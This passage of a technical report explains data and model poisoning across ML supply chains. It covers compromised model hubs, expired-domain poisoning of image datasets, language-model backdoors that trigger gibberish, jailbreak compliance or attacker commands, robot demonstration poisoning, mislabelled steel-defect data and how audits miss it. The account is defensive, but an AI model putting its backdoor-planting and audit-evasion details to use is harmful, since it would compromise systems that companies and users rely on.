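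These attackers wanted passwords, cryptocurrency and control of people's computers, and no one has reported that they tampered with training data. But an engineer may well try out a downloaded model on the same computer that holds the 40,000 bracket pictures. An intruder who controls that computer remotely could change labels or replace the finished weights, so ordinary malware can be the first step of a poisoning attack.

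### How flagged models spread through reuse

A warning on a model's page does little good if people keep using the model. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for the names of the 16,977 models that Insights DB had flagged as of January 2026. They found 3,757 of these models (22.1%) mentioned a total of 21,313 times across 5,040 projects. They also found flagged models in 1,239 Spaces, applications that run on Hugging Face.

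These are mentions, which don't prove that anyone ran the model. The most frequently mentioned model is a tiny one that Hugging Face publishes for software tests. A flag doesn't prove an attack either, because it may mean only that a file could run code when someone opens it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe their figures as potential exposure and don't claim that anyone exploited it.

To see how developers load such models, the researchers analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test code. They found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that might trigger the flagged problem, and 553 of these had no effective safeguard. In nearly half of the 553 (261), the developer had omitted or switched off a protection that the software offered for pickle files. The recurring patterns that the researchers extracted from this code included no checks of a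 model's origin or of its hash against a known value. The sample covers only public Python code, so an OEM's private training scripts may be better or worse.

The study also found 419 models that people had fine-tuned from 136 of the flagged ones. Together, the 419 had 22,963 downloads, and 43 of them were also flagged. That number probably understates the risk, since most of the 24 models fine-tuned from one popular text classifier had never been scanned. Hidden code doesn't necessarily carry over to a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning programs normally save the result in a new file. But a backdoor in the weights can survive fine-tuning, and a malware scan of the new file would not detect it. The scanner didn't check for data poisoning, so the study doesn't show whether any of the 419 models inherited a backdoor.

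The flagged model with the most descendants was YOLO11, with 100 models built directly on it and over 54,000 downloads. It is an object detector, so it is a natural starting point for an inspection camera. The company Ultralytics distributes it along with a Python package for loading and training such detectors.

In December 2024 attackers compromised the Ultralytics package. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the attackers tampered with the two program files that download and load models, so that the package ran cryptocurrency-mining software before it loaded anything. A scan of the model file would have found nothing, because the malicious code was in the software that opened it. The study found flagged models in 44 projects that used Ultralytics, but it doesn't sort projects by industry. It is not known how many manufacturers installed the compromised versions.

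### Pinned versions, hashes and signatures

A repository on a hub can change at any time, and a training script that asks for a model by name usually gets the latest version. Each saved version, called a commit, has its own identifier. The OEM's engineers can pin a version by putting its identifier in the script, which then fetches the same files every time. A company that had pinned a Mir2k model on 24 November would not have received the malicious template two days later. It would still have had the hidden program on its disk, because pinning preserves everything in the chosen version.

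Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that nothing enforces it. They contrast this with ordinary software packages, where developers have lockfiles that record each dependency's hash and tools that warn about known vulnerabilities.

To check the file itself, the engineers need a checksum that is hard to forge, called a cryptographic hash. The common method SHA-256 computes

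h = H(file),

where h is a number of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same h, and a change to a single weight gives a completely different one. To slip in a doctored file with the same hash as an approved one, an attacker would have to try around 2²⁵⁶ files, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, which is far beyond any computer.

The engineers compute h once, when they approve the download, and store it where neither the hub nor the training computer can change it. Before each training run they compute it again and stop if the two values differ. They need to do this for every file in the folder, since checking only the weights would miss a new template or brightness setting. Hashes can also identify files already known to be harmful. KIberblick recognised the copy on Ollama without downloading it, because its listed hash matched that of the malicious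 file.

The weak point is the first download. If the engineers compare the file with a hash on the publisher's page, an intruder who controls the page can replace both. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys. The publisher keeps one key private and uses it to compute a signature from the hash:

s = Sign(private key, h).

The publisher releases s with the file. The engineers compute h from what they have received and run

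Verify(public key, h, s),

which succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key. An intruder who can alter files on the hub but doesn't have the private key can't produce a valid s for a doctored file.

Checking a signature depends on having the right public key. Whoever uploaded the counterfeit Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. Only someone who compared that key with one obtained from OpenAI by another route would have detected the fraud. An attacker who steals the publisher's private key, or alters the weights before the publisher signs them, also gets a valid signature.

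Even if everyone is honest and the keys are secure, the signature covers only what happens after training. Suppose a reputable company trains φ on pictures from the web, and a stranger has planted a few thousand poisoned ones among them. The company doesn't notice because φ does well in its tests, so it signs and publishes the weights. The OEM pins the version, verifies the signature and finds that every hash matches, but this confirms only that it has an exact copy of a backdoored network. With a signed record of the training data, the OEM would at least know which datasets to investigate, though the company could be wrong about those as well.

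## Shared datasets from the web and from robot laboratories

A signed list of training datasets is less useful if a dataset can change while keeping its name. Many of the largest image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so everyone who trains on them downloads the images from the original websites. The maintainers publish lists because hundreds of terabytes of images are expensive to store, and because of copyright and privacy concerns.

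When a maintainer adds a picture's web address to a dataset's list, nothing guarantees that a user who visits the address two years later will receive the same picture. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this possible change.

### Buying a share of a dataset

Researchers have studied an attack that uses expired domains to poison datasets published as lists of picture addresses and captions. If a website's owner stops paying to renew its domain name, anyone can register the name and choose what the picture addresses on that domain return. An attacker can't edit the captions, which are in the published list, but can look for expired domains whose captions suit the attack.

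Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets for expired domains in 2022 and looked up the domains' prices in 2023. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned pictures it lists. For $1,000, the share an attacker could have controlled ranged from about 0.01% of the largest dataset to 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of celebrity faces. (These figures are from the paper's table; in the text they are 0.02% to 0.79%.) Older lists contain more expired domains, but new ones have them too. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out in August 2022, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

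To find out whether people still download these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Under a strict definition of a download, they counted more than 800 in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. Their servers returned only error messages.

Researchers tested data poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, from domains that could have been bought for a total of $1,000. The attack was meant to make the trained model misclassify one particular picture, and it succeeded 60% of the time.

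The researchers also looked for real attacks of this kind in two of the datasets by searching for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed. The only match belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements at every address. The search covered only part of the larger dataset and ended in 2022.

For the OEM in the bracket example, the percentages mean little for its public dataset of 8,000 metal pictures, because 0.01% of that is less than one picture. A single expired domain could still host hundreds of the listed pictures. The percentages matter more if the publisher of φ trained it on a large web collection.

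Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with a SHA-256 hash of every image. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper came without hashes.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

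Research on poisoning language models used to express the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amount needed grows with the dataset in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

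The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so larger models received more text, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A working backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

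The researchers measured this with perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the probability that a language model gives to token j after reading the tokens before it. Gibberish is hard to predict, so its perplexity is high. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text. With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poisoning rate fell more than twentyfold with little change in the effect.

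The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two smaller tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a chat model so that the trigger made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. They didn't test models with more than 13 billion weights, or whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

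Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined a more harmful behaviour and included the later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing the trigger, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. The agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tests.

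The attack needed far more than 250 documents. The researchers equate a rate of 0.1% with roughly half a million. When they cut the number to 2,500 and used a rare string as the trigger, which was already less effective, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of the test requests in a single training run. Since all the models trained on the same amount of text, the study can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage.

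It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean instruction training, their larger models kept less of the bias than the smaller ones. Both results may be right, because the two studies tested different behaviours and model sizes.

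### Why the number and the percentage call for different defences

If a dataset has N examples and k of them are poisoned, the poisoning rate is p = k/N. When an attack's success depends on p, a company can protect itself by adding clean data. Doubling N this way halves p, and the attacker has to supply twice as many poisoned examples to restore the original rate. Limiting each contributor to a small share of the data also helps.

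Where success depends on k alone, more clean data gives no protection, and it makes the poison harder to find. If a reviewer reads n randomly chosen examples, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned example is about

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ.

If a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, someone who reads 10,000 documents at random has a 0.25% chance of finding one. The company therefore has to control how each item gets into the dataset, or use a filter that misses almost nothing. If a filter removes 95% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through can submit 5,000.

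In the bracket example, 250 pictures would be 0.6% of the training data, and one labeller could easily poison that many. But the evidence that the number needed is nearly constant comes from language models, and it may not apply to a model that sorts photographs.

### Robots that learn from other people's demonstrations

A robot arm can learn a task from recordings of someone guiding an arm through it. Each recording, called a demonstration or an episode, pairs the camera images at each moment (s) with the demonstrator's action (a). In behavioural cloning, a training program uses the recorded actions as labels to fit a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action for a given view.

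Recording demonstrations takes time, so laboratories share them. Open X-Embodiment combines recordings from many kinds of robot and many institutions, according to *From bits to atoms* (2026). The open-source robotics library LeRobot has a more open collection. According to Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, it contains 481 datasets with 22,900 episodes, contributed by practitioners in laboratories, homes and elsewhere. They warn that nothing guarantees the contributors are honest. An attacker would probably need access to a participating institution to tamper with Open X-Embodiment, whereas a single dishonest hobbyist might be able to poison LeRobot's collection.

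An attacker can poison demonstrations without changing the recorded actions. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tried this on a simulated racing car that can accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. They added a red square of 3 × 3 pixels to the corner of 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, which made up 2.31% of the whole dataset. The recorded action remained "accelerate", so someone checking the actions would find no mistakes.

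Without the square, the poisoned policy drove almost as well as a clean one, with an average score of 839 against 841. When the researchers added the square to test frames, the poisoned policy chose to accelerate in 96.5% of them, compared with 30.8% for the clean policy.

How much the score fell depended on when the trigger appeared. When the researchers inserted the square in 100 randomly chosen frames per run, the average score fell only from 833 to 795, since accelerating on a straight road does little harm. When they waited until the policy was almost certain of some other action, such as turning in a sharp bend, the score fell to −4,732, though the runs varied enormously. With a less conspicuous square of grey noise, well-timed triggers reduced the score from 858 to 577.

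The experiment covered one video game and a small network, and the demonstrator was a trained program. The attacker could edit the whole dataset and later insert the square into the live camera picture, which is harder than placing an object in front of the camera. The experiment is good evidence that a dataset can be unsafe even when its actions are correct, but it is weak evidence about robot arms.

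Bühler and Schutera tested poisoning on a real robot arm, the inexpensive SO-101. The arm runs smolVLA, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs movements. They fine-tuned the model on 320 clean episodes of picking up a Lego brick and placing it on a square, plus one or three poisoned episodes. In the poisoned episodes, the instruction contained a made-up trigger word, the camera picture did not change, and a single arm position replaced all the recorded actions.

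| Model | Success with a normal instruction | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoned episodes | about 50% | 27.8% |
| One poisoned episode | about 50% | 6.7% |
| Three poisoned episodes | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, a rate of about 1%, the arm failed in all 90 attempts with the trigger word and went to the fixed position instead. Part of the drop in success came from the unusual word itself, which also made the clean model perform worse. The test involved one task, one arm and one trigger word. Bühler and Schutera estimate that 1% of the LeRobot collection would be about 230 episodes. Three episodes might be enough if the number matters more than the percentage, but they leave that question open.

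Making a robot fail is easier than making it carry out a different task from start to finish. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder attack in simulation, with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. Two earlier methods succeeded in only 8% to 18% of cases on average, depending on the model. The paper's own method averaged 78.2%, but it requires control of the fine-tuning, because it trains separate sets of weights on the clean and the poisoned demonstrations and then merges them. A dishonest training firm or publisher of weights could do this, but a contributor of data could not.

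Many robot experiments also assume more poisoned data than a single contributor to a large collection could supply. *State Backdoor* (2026), a study of five real robot tasks, mainly uses a poisoning rate of 10%, which is only ten of the 100 recordings for each task. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes attacks in simulation and on physical robots that replace the recorded actions in a small fraction of the demonstrations with a complete sequence chosen by the attacker.

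Laboratories also share the virtual objects that robots practise on in simulation. Each object usually has one shape for drawing it and another for calculating contact. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) describes an attack that alters only the contact shape. The object looks right and the robot learns to handle it in simulation, but the robot performs poorly with the real object. The attacker needs no access to the victim's training system.

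### Frozen copies, hashes, contributor records and filters

The OEM can store a public dataset on its own server and train every later model on that copy. Like pinning a model version, this protects the OEM from later changes, such as web domains getting new owners, but not from poison already in the data.

An attacker can poison Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which many language models train on, by adding false text to an article shortly before the snapshot program reaches it. Editors may remove the text soon afterwards, but the snapshot keeps it. Carlini and colleagues found that the program visits articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles in this way, ignoring bans and limits on editing. They recommended holding each snapshot back and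 applying later corrections before release. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Hashes can protect single pictures as they do model files. The maintainer publishes a hash of each picture, and the download program discards any picture whose hash differs. This catches every later substitution, but it also discards pictures that a website has merely resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million, a third of the dataset, matched their original hashes. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that passes the check.

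Users also have to check the hashes. Two of the older face datasets had published hashes for years, but Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one that verified them. Checking doesn't help if an attacker bought the domain before the maintainer computed the hash, or uploaded a robot episode that was poisoned from the start, because the hash then matches the poisoned file.

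Contributor records show who supplied each item, when and, for robot data, on which machine. They are mainly useful after an attack, when the OEM can remove everything from whoever supplied a poisoned episode and retrain. They are less effective at preventing attacks, because an attacker can open several accounts or take over an honest contributor's. A limit of 1% per contributor would also have allowed the three episodes that disabled the SO-101. For a model that starts from someone else's weights, there may be no records. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that roboticists often can't see all the data behind the models they build on.

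Filters remove a great deal of web text, but much of what they remove is harmless. Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker who posts poison in the comment sections of websites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages; text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted poison, and 5.5% of that survived the filters for length, language and quality. Overall,

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

so about 0.13% of attempts would reach the training data. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting makes feasible. The filters removed pages with ordinary comments at nearly the same rate, so they were judging the quality of the page and not detecting poison.

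Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, the rewriting removed the less natural kinds of poison, including text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two thirds of the planted claims survived. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose worked better than imitation conversations, which a filter could recognise more easily.

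Robot datasets are small enough for people to inspect. Watching all 323 of Bühler and Schutera's training episodes, at 15 seconds each, would take about 80 minutes. Watching a random tenth would give only a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the three poisoned episodes. At the same length per episode, the whole LeRobot collection would take around 95 hours, which is feasible for a company. The reviewer would also have to compare the recorded actions with the movement in the video. A simple program could flag Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes, because neither the picture nor the action changes in them. It would miss the red squares in the racing game, where the actions are correct and the car moves normally.

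Because developers can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. The equivalent for a robot would be a separate controller that limits speed, force and reach. It could prevent a dangerous movement, but it wouldn't help if the arm, like the SO-101, moved to a harmless position and stayed there instead of doing its job.

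## Steel inspection and outsourced labelling

A contractor who labels pictures for an inspection model can poison it by mislabelling enough of them, without planting a trigger or altering any images. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) measured how much wrong labels damage a model that looks for flaws in steel, and compared this with the damage from altered pictures. The researchers work at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the Finnish research centre VTT and the company PREDICT.

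### Two attacks on a steel inspection model

The researchers trained a popular object detection model on pictures from an industrial steel dataset. The model draws a box around each defect and classifies it, so each training label gives the box's position, width and height, and the defect's class.

In the study, the attacker tries to make the model misjudge how critical a defect is, get its size wrong, or miss it. A dishonest labeller could try to cause the first error by changing the class of the defect's bounding box, the second by drawing the box too small, and the third by deleting the box. The researchers compared label poisoning with image poisoning, which alters the pictures.

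Label poisoning could cause significant errors in criticality and size with less than 12% of the training data compromised. The paper's abstract includes no similar claim about missed defects. Image poisoning had little effect on accuracy, even when more than half of the samples in a class were poisoned.

The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the 50% is a share of one kind of defect and the 12% is a share of the whole dataset. In a dataset with six equally common kinds of defect, half of one kind is only about 8% of the data. The study is good evidence that false labels did more damage, but it doesn't show that a model tolerates four times as many poisoned pictures as poisoned labels.

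In the bracket example, 12% of the training data is 4,800 pictures. One labeller handles only 1,400, so an attack on that scale would require the contracting firm itself or someone with an administrator's login. A single labeller could still falsify the labels on most examples of one uncommon defect.

### Why false labels do more damage

Suppose many cracks look alike, and a share q of them carry the false label "scratch". If the model gives "crack" a probability u and "scratch" the rest, its average error in training is

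L(u) = −(1 − q) ln u − q ln(1 − u).

This is smallest at u = 1 − q, so training pushes the model's confidence in "crack" towards the share of correct labels. If q is 12%, the model still predicts "crack", with 88% confidence, but once q passes 50%, it predicts "scratch".

An attacker with a limited number of false labels does best to use them on one kind of defect. If cracks make up a fifth of the training data, falsely labelling 12% of the data is enough to mislabel 60% of the cracks, and the model's confidence in the right label for a crack falls to 40%. If the cracks are 10 mm long and 60% of their bounding boxes show them as 5 mm, a model that minimises squared error predicts the average length, 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 mm.

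Deleting the boxes trains the model to treat the cracks as plain steel, and its confidence in a defect also falls towards 40%. A detector set to report anything above 25% would still report the cracks, so an attacker may need more false labels to make it miss defects than to achieve either of the other two goals. Real cracks don't all look alike, so these figures are only a rough guide.

An altered picture with a correct label is a harder training example that still has the right answer. Engineers often blur or darken training pictures themselves to make a model more robust. If an attacker smears half the pictures of cracks, the model can still learn what a crack looks like from the other half.

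An attacker can add the same small patch to many pictures of one class, without changing their labels, so that the model treats the patch as a sign of that class. *Pick your Poison* (2023) tested this with a tiny picture of an apple as the patch. To have a similar effect, the attack needed more poisoned samples than a version that also changed the labels. This is probably because the model can already recognise the class from the object in the picture and hardly needs the patch.

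Even when an attacker changes both the images and the labels, the changed labels may cause most of the effect. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, used 1,456 pictures of cars, military trucks and tanks. The researchers added a coloured patch to some of the training pictures and relabelled every vehicle in those pictures as a military truck. The table gives their results for the detector YOLOv10 across nine patch sizes. The F1 score combines precision and recall, so both false alarms and missed objects lower it.

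| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 94.9% |
| 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2% |
| 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1% |
| 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7% |

At a poisoning rate of 40%, an ordinary accuracy test would show a loss of 18 to 30 points. The models also mistook other vehicles for trucks, often as frequently in pictures without the patch as in pictures with it. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the models had learned at least partly from the false labels themselves instead of linking the patch to trucks.

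The same attack, called BadDet, did better in its original tests, with success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% on two standard datasets at a poisoning rate of 30%. *Object Detection Poisoning*, from the documentation of the security testing tool Armory, lists four versions of BadDet, all of which change labels as well as pictures. In one, the attacker adds the patch to certain objects and deletes their boxes, so that the model later overlooks any such object with a patch on it. In a steel plant, this version could train an inspection model to miss cracks that carry a particular mark.

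### Stronger attacks on images

The steel study's result for images probably wouldn't hold against every attacker. The red square in Kalra and colleagues' racing game worked even though every recorded action was correct, and Lu and colleagues' altered photographs seriously damaged a model with a frozen feature extractor. A small effect on accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor.

*SHM* (2026), from the French institute CEA-List, describes an attack closer to metal inspection. The researchers fitted a metal plate with piezoelectric sensors and trained a network to estimate the position and size of defects from the signals. Placing an object on the plate as a trigger made the model miss a real defect in over 80% of physical trials, and a digital version worked in over 90%. The physical attack is harder because the object and the defect affect each other's signals.

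The attackers had paired the trigger with a false output during training, so the attack involved more than changing the sensor data. The figures come from an institute's announcement of work that its researchers had not yet submitted to a major conference.

Some image checks can find patches before training. Liezenga and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, on everyday photographs. It rebuilds a patch less accurately than ordinary scenery, so a large error in one area suggests a patch. In tests on vehicle pictures, a randomly chosen picture with a patch scored as more suspicious than one without a patch 94.1% of the time. The figure for PaDiM, a method from industrial inspection, was 53.8%, where chance would give 50%. On steel, the autoencoder might rebuild a real defect as poorly as a patch. These checks also can't find a false label on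 an unaltered picture, because they examine only the image.

### What a contractor controls

Companies outsource data work mainly to save money, according to Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* ("connectionist" refers mainly to neural networks). They add that local data protection law is another reason developers often obtain whole datasets from abroad.

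A labelling contractor receives finished pictures and returns classes and boxes. If the OEM keeps a hash of each picture, it can check whether anyone has altered the pictures. It can't check the labels this way, because there is no earlier version to compare them with.

A collection contractor chooses what to photograph. Suppose it photographs every scratched bracket on a dark mat and every undamaged one on a light mat. Every picture is real and every label is correct, but the model may learn to classify brackets by the colour of the mat. Or the contractor may never photograph hairline cracks, so the model has no examples of them. In either case, someone relabelling the pictures would find no mistakes. Test pictures from the same contractor would have the same flaw, and Berghoff and colleagues warn that a model can do well on a test set by learning accidental patterns.

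To limit this risk, the OEM can specify by serial number which parts the contractor must photograph and against what background. It can compare the mix of defects in the photographs with the factories' own scrap records. It should also take its own test pictures, preferably on a working production line.

Berghoff and colleagues consider it safest not to rely on other people's data or models at all. Where that isn't feasible, they recommend documenting every step and protecting the data with hashes and signatures. They also advise companies to check how reliable their labellers are and to inspect random samples of labels produced outside the company.

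They also suggest training several models on largely separate data and comparing their answers. An OEM could split the labelling between two contractors, train one model on each half and examine the pictures on which the models disagree. Each model would then learn from less data, which could make it somewhat less accurate.

### Careless and malicious labelling

A well-documented recent case of bad contract work concerns language models. Scale AI, a large American data-labelling company, ran a programme called Bulba Experts to help train Google's AI systems, and was supposed to staff it with specialists. According to Futurism, which relayed a 2025 report by Inc. based on internal documents, contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, submitting gibberish, false information and text written by GPT, and in many cases were still paid.

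Nothing in the account suggests that these contributors wanted Google's models to fail. They were independent contractors, and a simpler explanation is that they wanted to be paid for little work. The clearest claim of sabotage by labellers remains one anonymous answer in Grosse and colleagues' survey of practitioners.

The data alone may not show whether false labels came from boredom or sabotage. A labeller who clicks at random makes errors of every kind, and a model can still work well despite many of those. But a bored labeller may click "pass" on all 1,400 bracket pictures to finish sooner. If a tenth of them show defects, this adds 140 false passes, the same labels a saboteur might have entered. A logged time of half a second per picture would suggest boredom. The OEM could then change how it pays and supervises labellers, whereas sabotage would call for limits on who can edit labels.

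Weak control over documents creates another opening for data poisoning. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider reviewed 85 of Scale AI's Google Docs, which held instructions, training data and other project material for major clients. Anyone with the link could open the files, and some were editable. The report isn't evidence that anyone tampered with them.

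For an OEM, an altered instruction could do more harm than one dishonest worker. Suppose an intruder edits the labelling guide so that the longest acceptable scratch is 5 mm instead of 2 mm. Honest workers will then label 4 mm scratches "pass". Comparing two workers' labels for the same picture won't reveal the problem, because they will agree. Only someone working from the OEM's own copy of the rules would notice.

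### How many labels to check

Suppose a share p of the contractor's labels is false, and a trusted person relabels n randomly chosen pictures without seeing the contractor's answers. As in a search for poisoned documents, the chance of catching at least one false label is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of false labels | Chance with 50 checks | Chance with 600 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
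| 12% | 99.8% | almost 100% | 24 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 95% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 45% | about 3,000 |

Checking fifty pictures, perhaps half an hour's work, would almost certainly reveal a false label if the attack were on the scale of the one in the steel study. If a small fraction p of the labels is false, the OEM needs to check about 3/p pictures for a 95% chance of finding one. If the attacker used a tenth as many false labels, the OEM would have to check ten times as many pictures for the same chance.

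These figures assume that the contractor makes no honest mistakes, so that one false label is enough to raise suspicion. However, Berghoff and colleagues cite error rates of up to 30% in existing datasets. Surface defects are especially hard to label because, as *Learning Trustworthy Model from Noisy Labels based on Rough Set* (2023) explains, the defect and its background are often the same material, with similar colours and textures. The edge of the defect is a region rather than a sharp line, so the noise in such labels is mostly inconsistency between labels rather than plain error.

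Suppose honest disagreement affects 5% of the labels, and the OEM raises an alarm if it disagrees with six or more of 50 labels. A batch without an attack would trigger the alarm about 4% of the time. An attack that falsified another 12% of the labels would trigger it about 87% of the time, down from 99.8% but still useful.

The check is almost useless against an attack on 0.5% of the labels. In 600 relabelled pictures, the OEM would expect about 30 disagreements without the attack and 33 with it, while chance alone typically moves the count by about five. To catch such an attack 95% of the time with 5% false alarms, the OEM would have to relabel about 21,500 of the contractor's 28,000 pictures and know the exact rate of disagreement without an attack.

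An attack on defect size is even easier to hide among honest disagreements between labellers. Auditors often count two boxes as matching if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. If an attacker shrinks a box's width and height by 25% around the same centre, the ratio is 0.75² = 0.56, so the boxes still match. An 8 mm defect is then labelled as 6 mm, and the audit shows no disagreement.

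The OEM can check the direction of the differences instead. Honest labellers should draw some boxes too large and others too small, but an attacker who wants defects to look minor always draws them too small. If honest measurements typically vary by 20% and an attacker has shrunk 12% of the boxes by a quarter, the average falls by 3%. The OEM would need to relabel roughly 500 boxes to detect that reliably.

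### Attacks on a rare defect

An attacker can do serious harm with very few false labels by targeting a rare defect. Suppose only 28 of the contractor's 28,000 pictures show a certain deep crack, and someone labels all of them "pass". All the contractor's examples of this crack then train the model to accept it. Only 0.1% of the labels are false, so a check of 600 has a 45% chance of including at least one. Any false label that is found will be among about 30 honest disagreements.

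The accuracy test would probably miss it too. If deep cracks are equally rare among the OEM's 2,000 test pictures, only two pictures show a deep crack, and getting both wrong lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Berghoff and colleagues point out that attacks on a subset of the data are harder to detect and advise choosing the test measures carefully. The OEM could report accuracy separately for each kind of defect, but it would need many more than two pictures of deep cracks for a meaningful figure.

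Checking extra pictures of the rare defect does not work if the auditors use the contractor's labels to find them. All 28 pictures are now labelled "pass", so a search for "deep crack" returns nothing.

The OEM can start instead from a few deep cracks that it has photographed and labelled itself. It uses φ to find the 200 contractor pictures with the most similar features, and one person relabels them all. If at least half of the 28 are among the 200, the relabelling will find at least 14 false passes of the same kind, which would be hard to explain as honest disagreement. *SAGE* (2026) develops a cleaning method that also uses similarity to verified examples.

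Relabelling can still miss a picture that an attacker has altered without changing its label, as *SAGE* points out.

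## A water plant's attack detector retrained on false sensor readings

A detector that watches a water treatment plant for attacks usually learns what normal operation looks like from unlabeled readings from the plant's own sensors, so nobody can check the data by relabeling a sample and comparing the answers. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested whether an attacker who controls one of those sensors could train such a detector to accept a dangerous false reading.

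Sensors in a water plant measure levels, flows and pressures and send the readings to a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that opens valves and starts pumps. If a level sensor reports too little water in a full tank, the controller keeps filling it. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes this danger for the testbed that Kravchik and colleagues used. Lowered readings there can wrongly start a pump and make an overflow more likely. The detector runs on a separate network and receives the same readings as the controller. It should raise an alarm when the readings are inconsistent, for example when water flows into a tank but the reported level doesn't rise.

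### How the detector works and why engineers retrain it

The detector is an autoencoder, like the one Liezenga and colleagues used to find patches in pictures, but it compresses and rebuilds short stretches of sensor readings. It has trained only on normal operation, so a large error suggests that something is wrong in the plant. At each time t, the detector computes

r(t) = maxᵢ |x̂ᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t)|,

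where xᵢ(t) is the reading of signal i and x̂ᵢ(t) is the rebuilt value. The error r(t) is therefore that of the worst-rebuilt signal. The alarm goes off only if r(t) exceeds a threshold τ at every reading in a window of length W, so a brief electrical spike does not trigger it. The researchers scaled the data so that each signal's normal range had a width of 1. Their usual threshold of 0.2 thus allows an error of a fifth of that range.

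A detector trained once becomes outdated as pumps wear, filters clog and demand changes. Researchers call this concept drift. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) defines it as a difference between the joint probability distributions of inputs x and labels y at two times,

p₁(x, y) ≠ p₂(x, y).

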